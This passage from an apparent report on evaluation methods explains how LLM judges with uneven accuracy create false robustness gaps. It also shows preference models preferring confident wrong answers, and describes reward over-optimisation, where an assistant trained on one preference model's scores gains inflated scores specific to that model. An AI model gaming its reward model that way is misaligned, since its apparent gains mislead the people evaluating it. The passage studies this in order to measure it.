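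Differences of this kind can create a robustness gap out of nothing. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of both inside and outside questions correctly. A judge marks each answer right or wrong, and its verdict is accurate 85% of the time on inside answers and 65% of the time on outside ones. The share of answers that it marks right is

- inside: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%
- outside: 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59%

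The judge reports a gap of 12 percentage points where there is none. Researchers can correct this if they know the judge's accuracy a in each group and its errors are equally likely in both directions:

true share = (reported share − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

For the outside answers, this gives (0.59 − 0.35) / 0.30 = 80%, as it should. But experts still have to check a sample of outside answers by hand to measure *a*, so the judge only reduces the need for them. A single overall figure, such as the 88% agreement between *AbstentionBench*'s judge and people, isn't enough for the correction.

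Using several judges doesn't solve the problem either, because agreement between them, like agreement between crowdworkers, is weak evidence that they are right. Tseng and colleagues had three models label each item, read one another's reasons and label it again, for up to two rounds. By the end the models agreed almost perfectly and were more accurate, but they still got some items wrong that at least one of them had first labelled correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The other two models changed theirs more readily, but not always for the better.

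The judges in both 2025 studies are older models, and current ones are probably more accurate overall. But current judges still make errors. The one in the 2026 *ScopeBench* tests, for example, counted some acceptable runs as violations. Higher average accuracy also wouldn't remove the false gap if judges were still more accurate in one domain than in the other.

### Preference models on unfamiliar answers

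A preference model is a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. It can score millions of answers with little compute, but its own training domain is limited to the replies those people compared.

Bai and colleagues tested their preference model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the better reply 86% of the time, above the average of 75% that another group had reported for people. But in three comparisons, it confidently chose a polished but misleading answer over one that admitted ignorance.

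In the worst case, someone asked how American presidential elections work. The better reply said that it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other wrongly claimed that there are 270 electors in all. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, whereas the preference model had learned only from replies written by models. Bai and colleagues suggest that the preference model failed because the text was outside its training distribution. Another possible cause is that the crowdworkers liked confident answers, in which case more data from them would not correct the error.

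Training an assistant to earn high scores can also push its answers outside the preference model's domain. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained an assistant on the scores of only one. The two models' scores for the assistant rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement was specific to that model. Two such models could also be compared on outside questions without training an assistant. If they disagree much more about outside answers than about inside ones, their scores are a poor measure of the robustness gap. Agreement would be less informative, since both models could have learned the same bias from the same crowdworkers.
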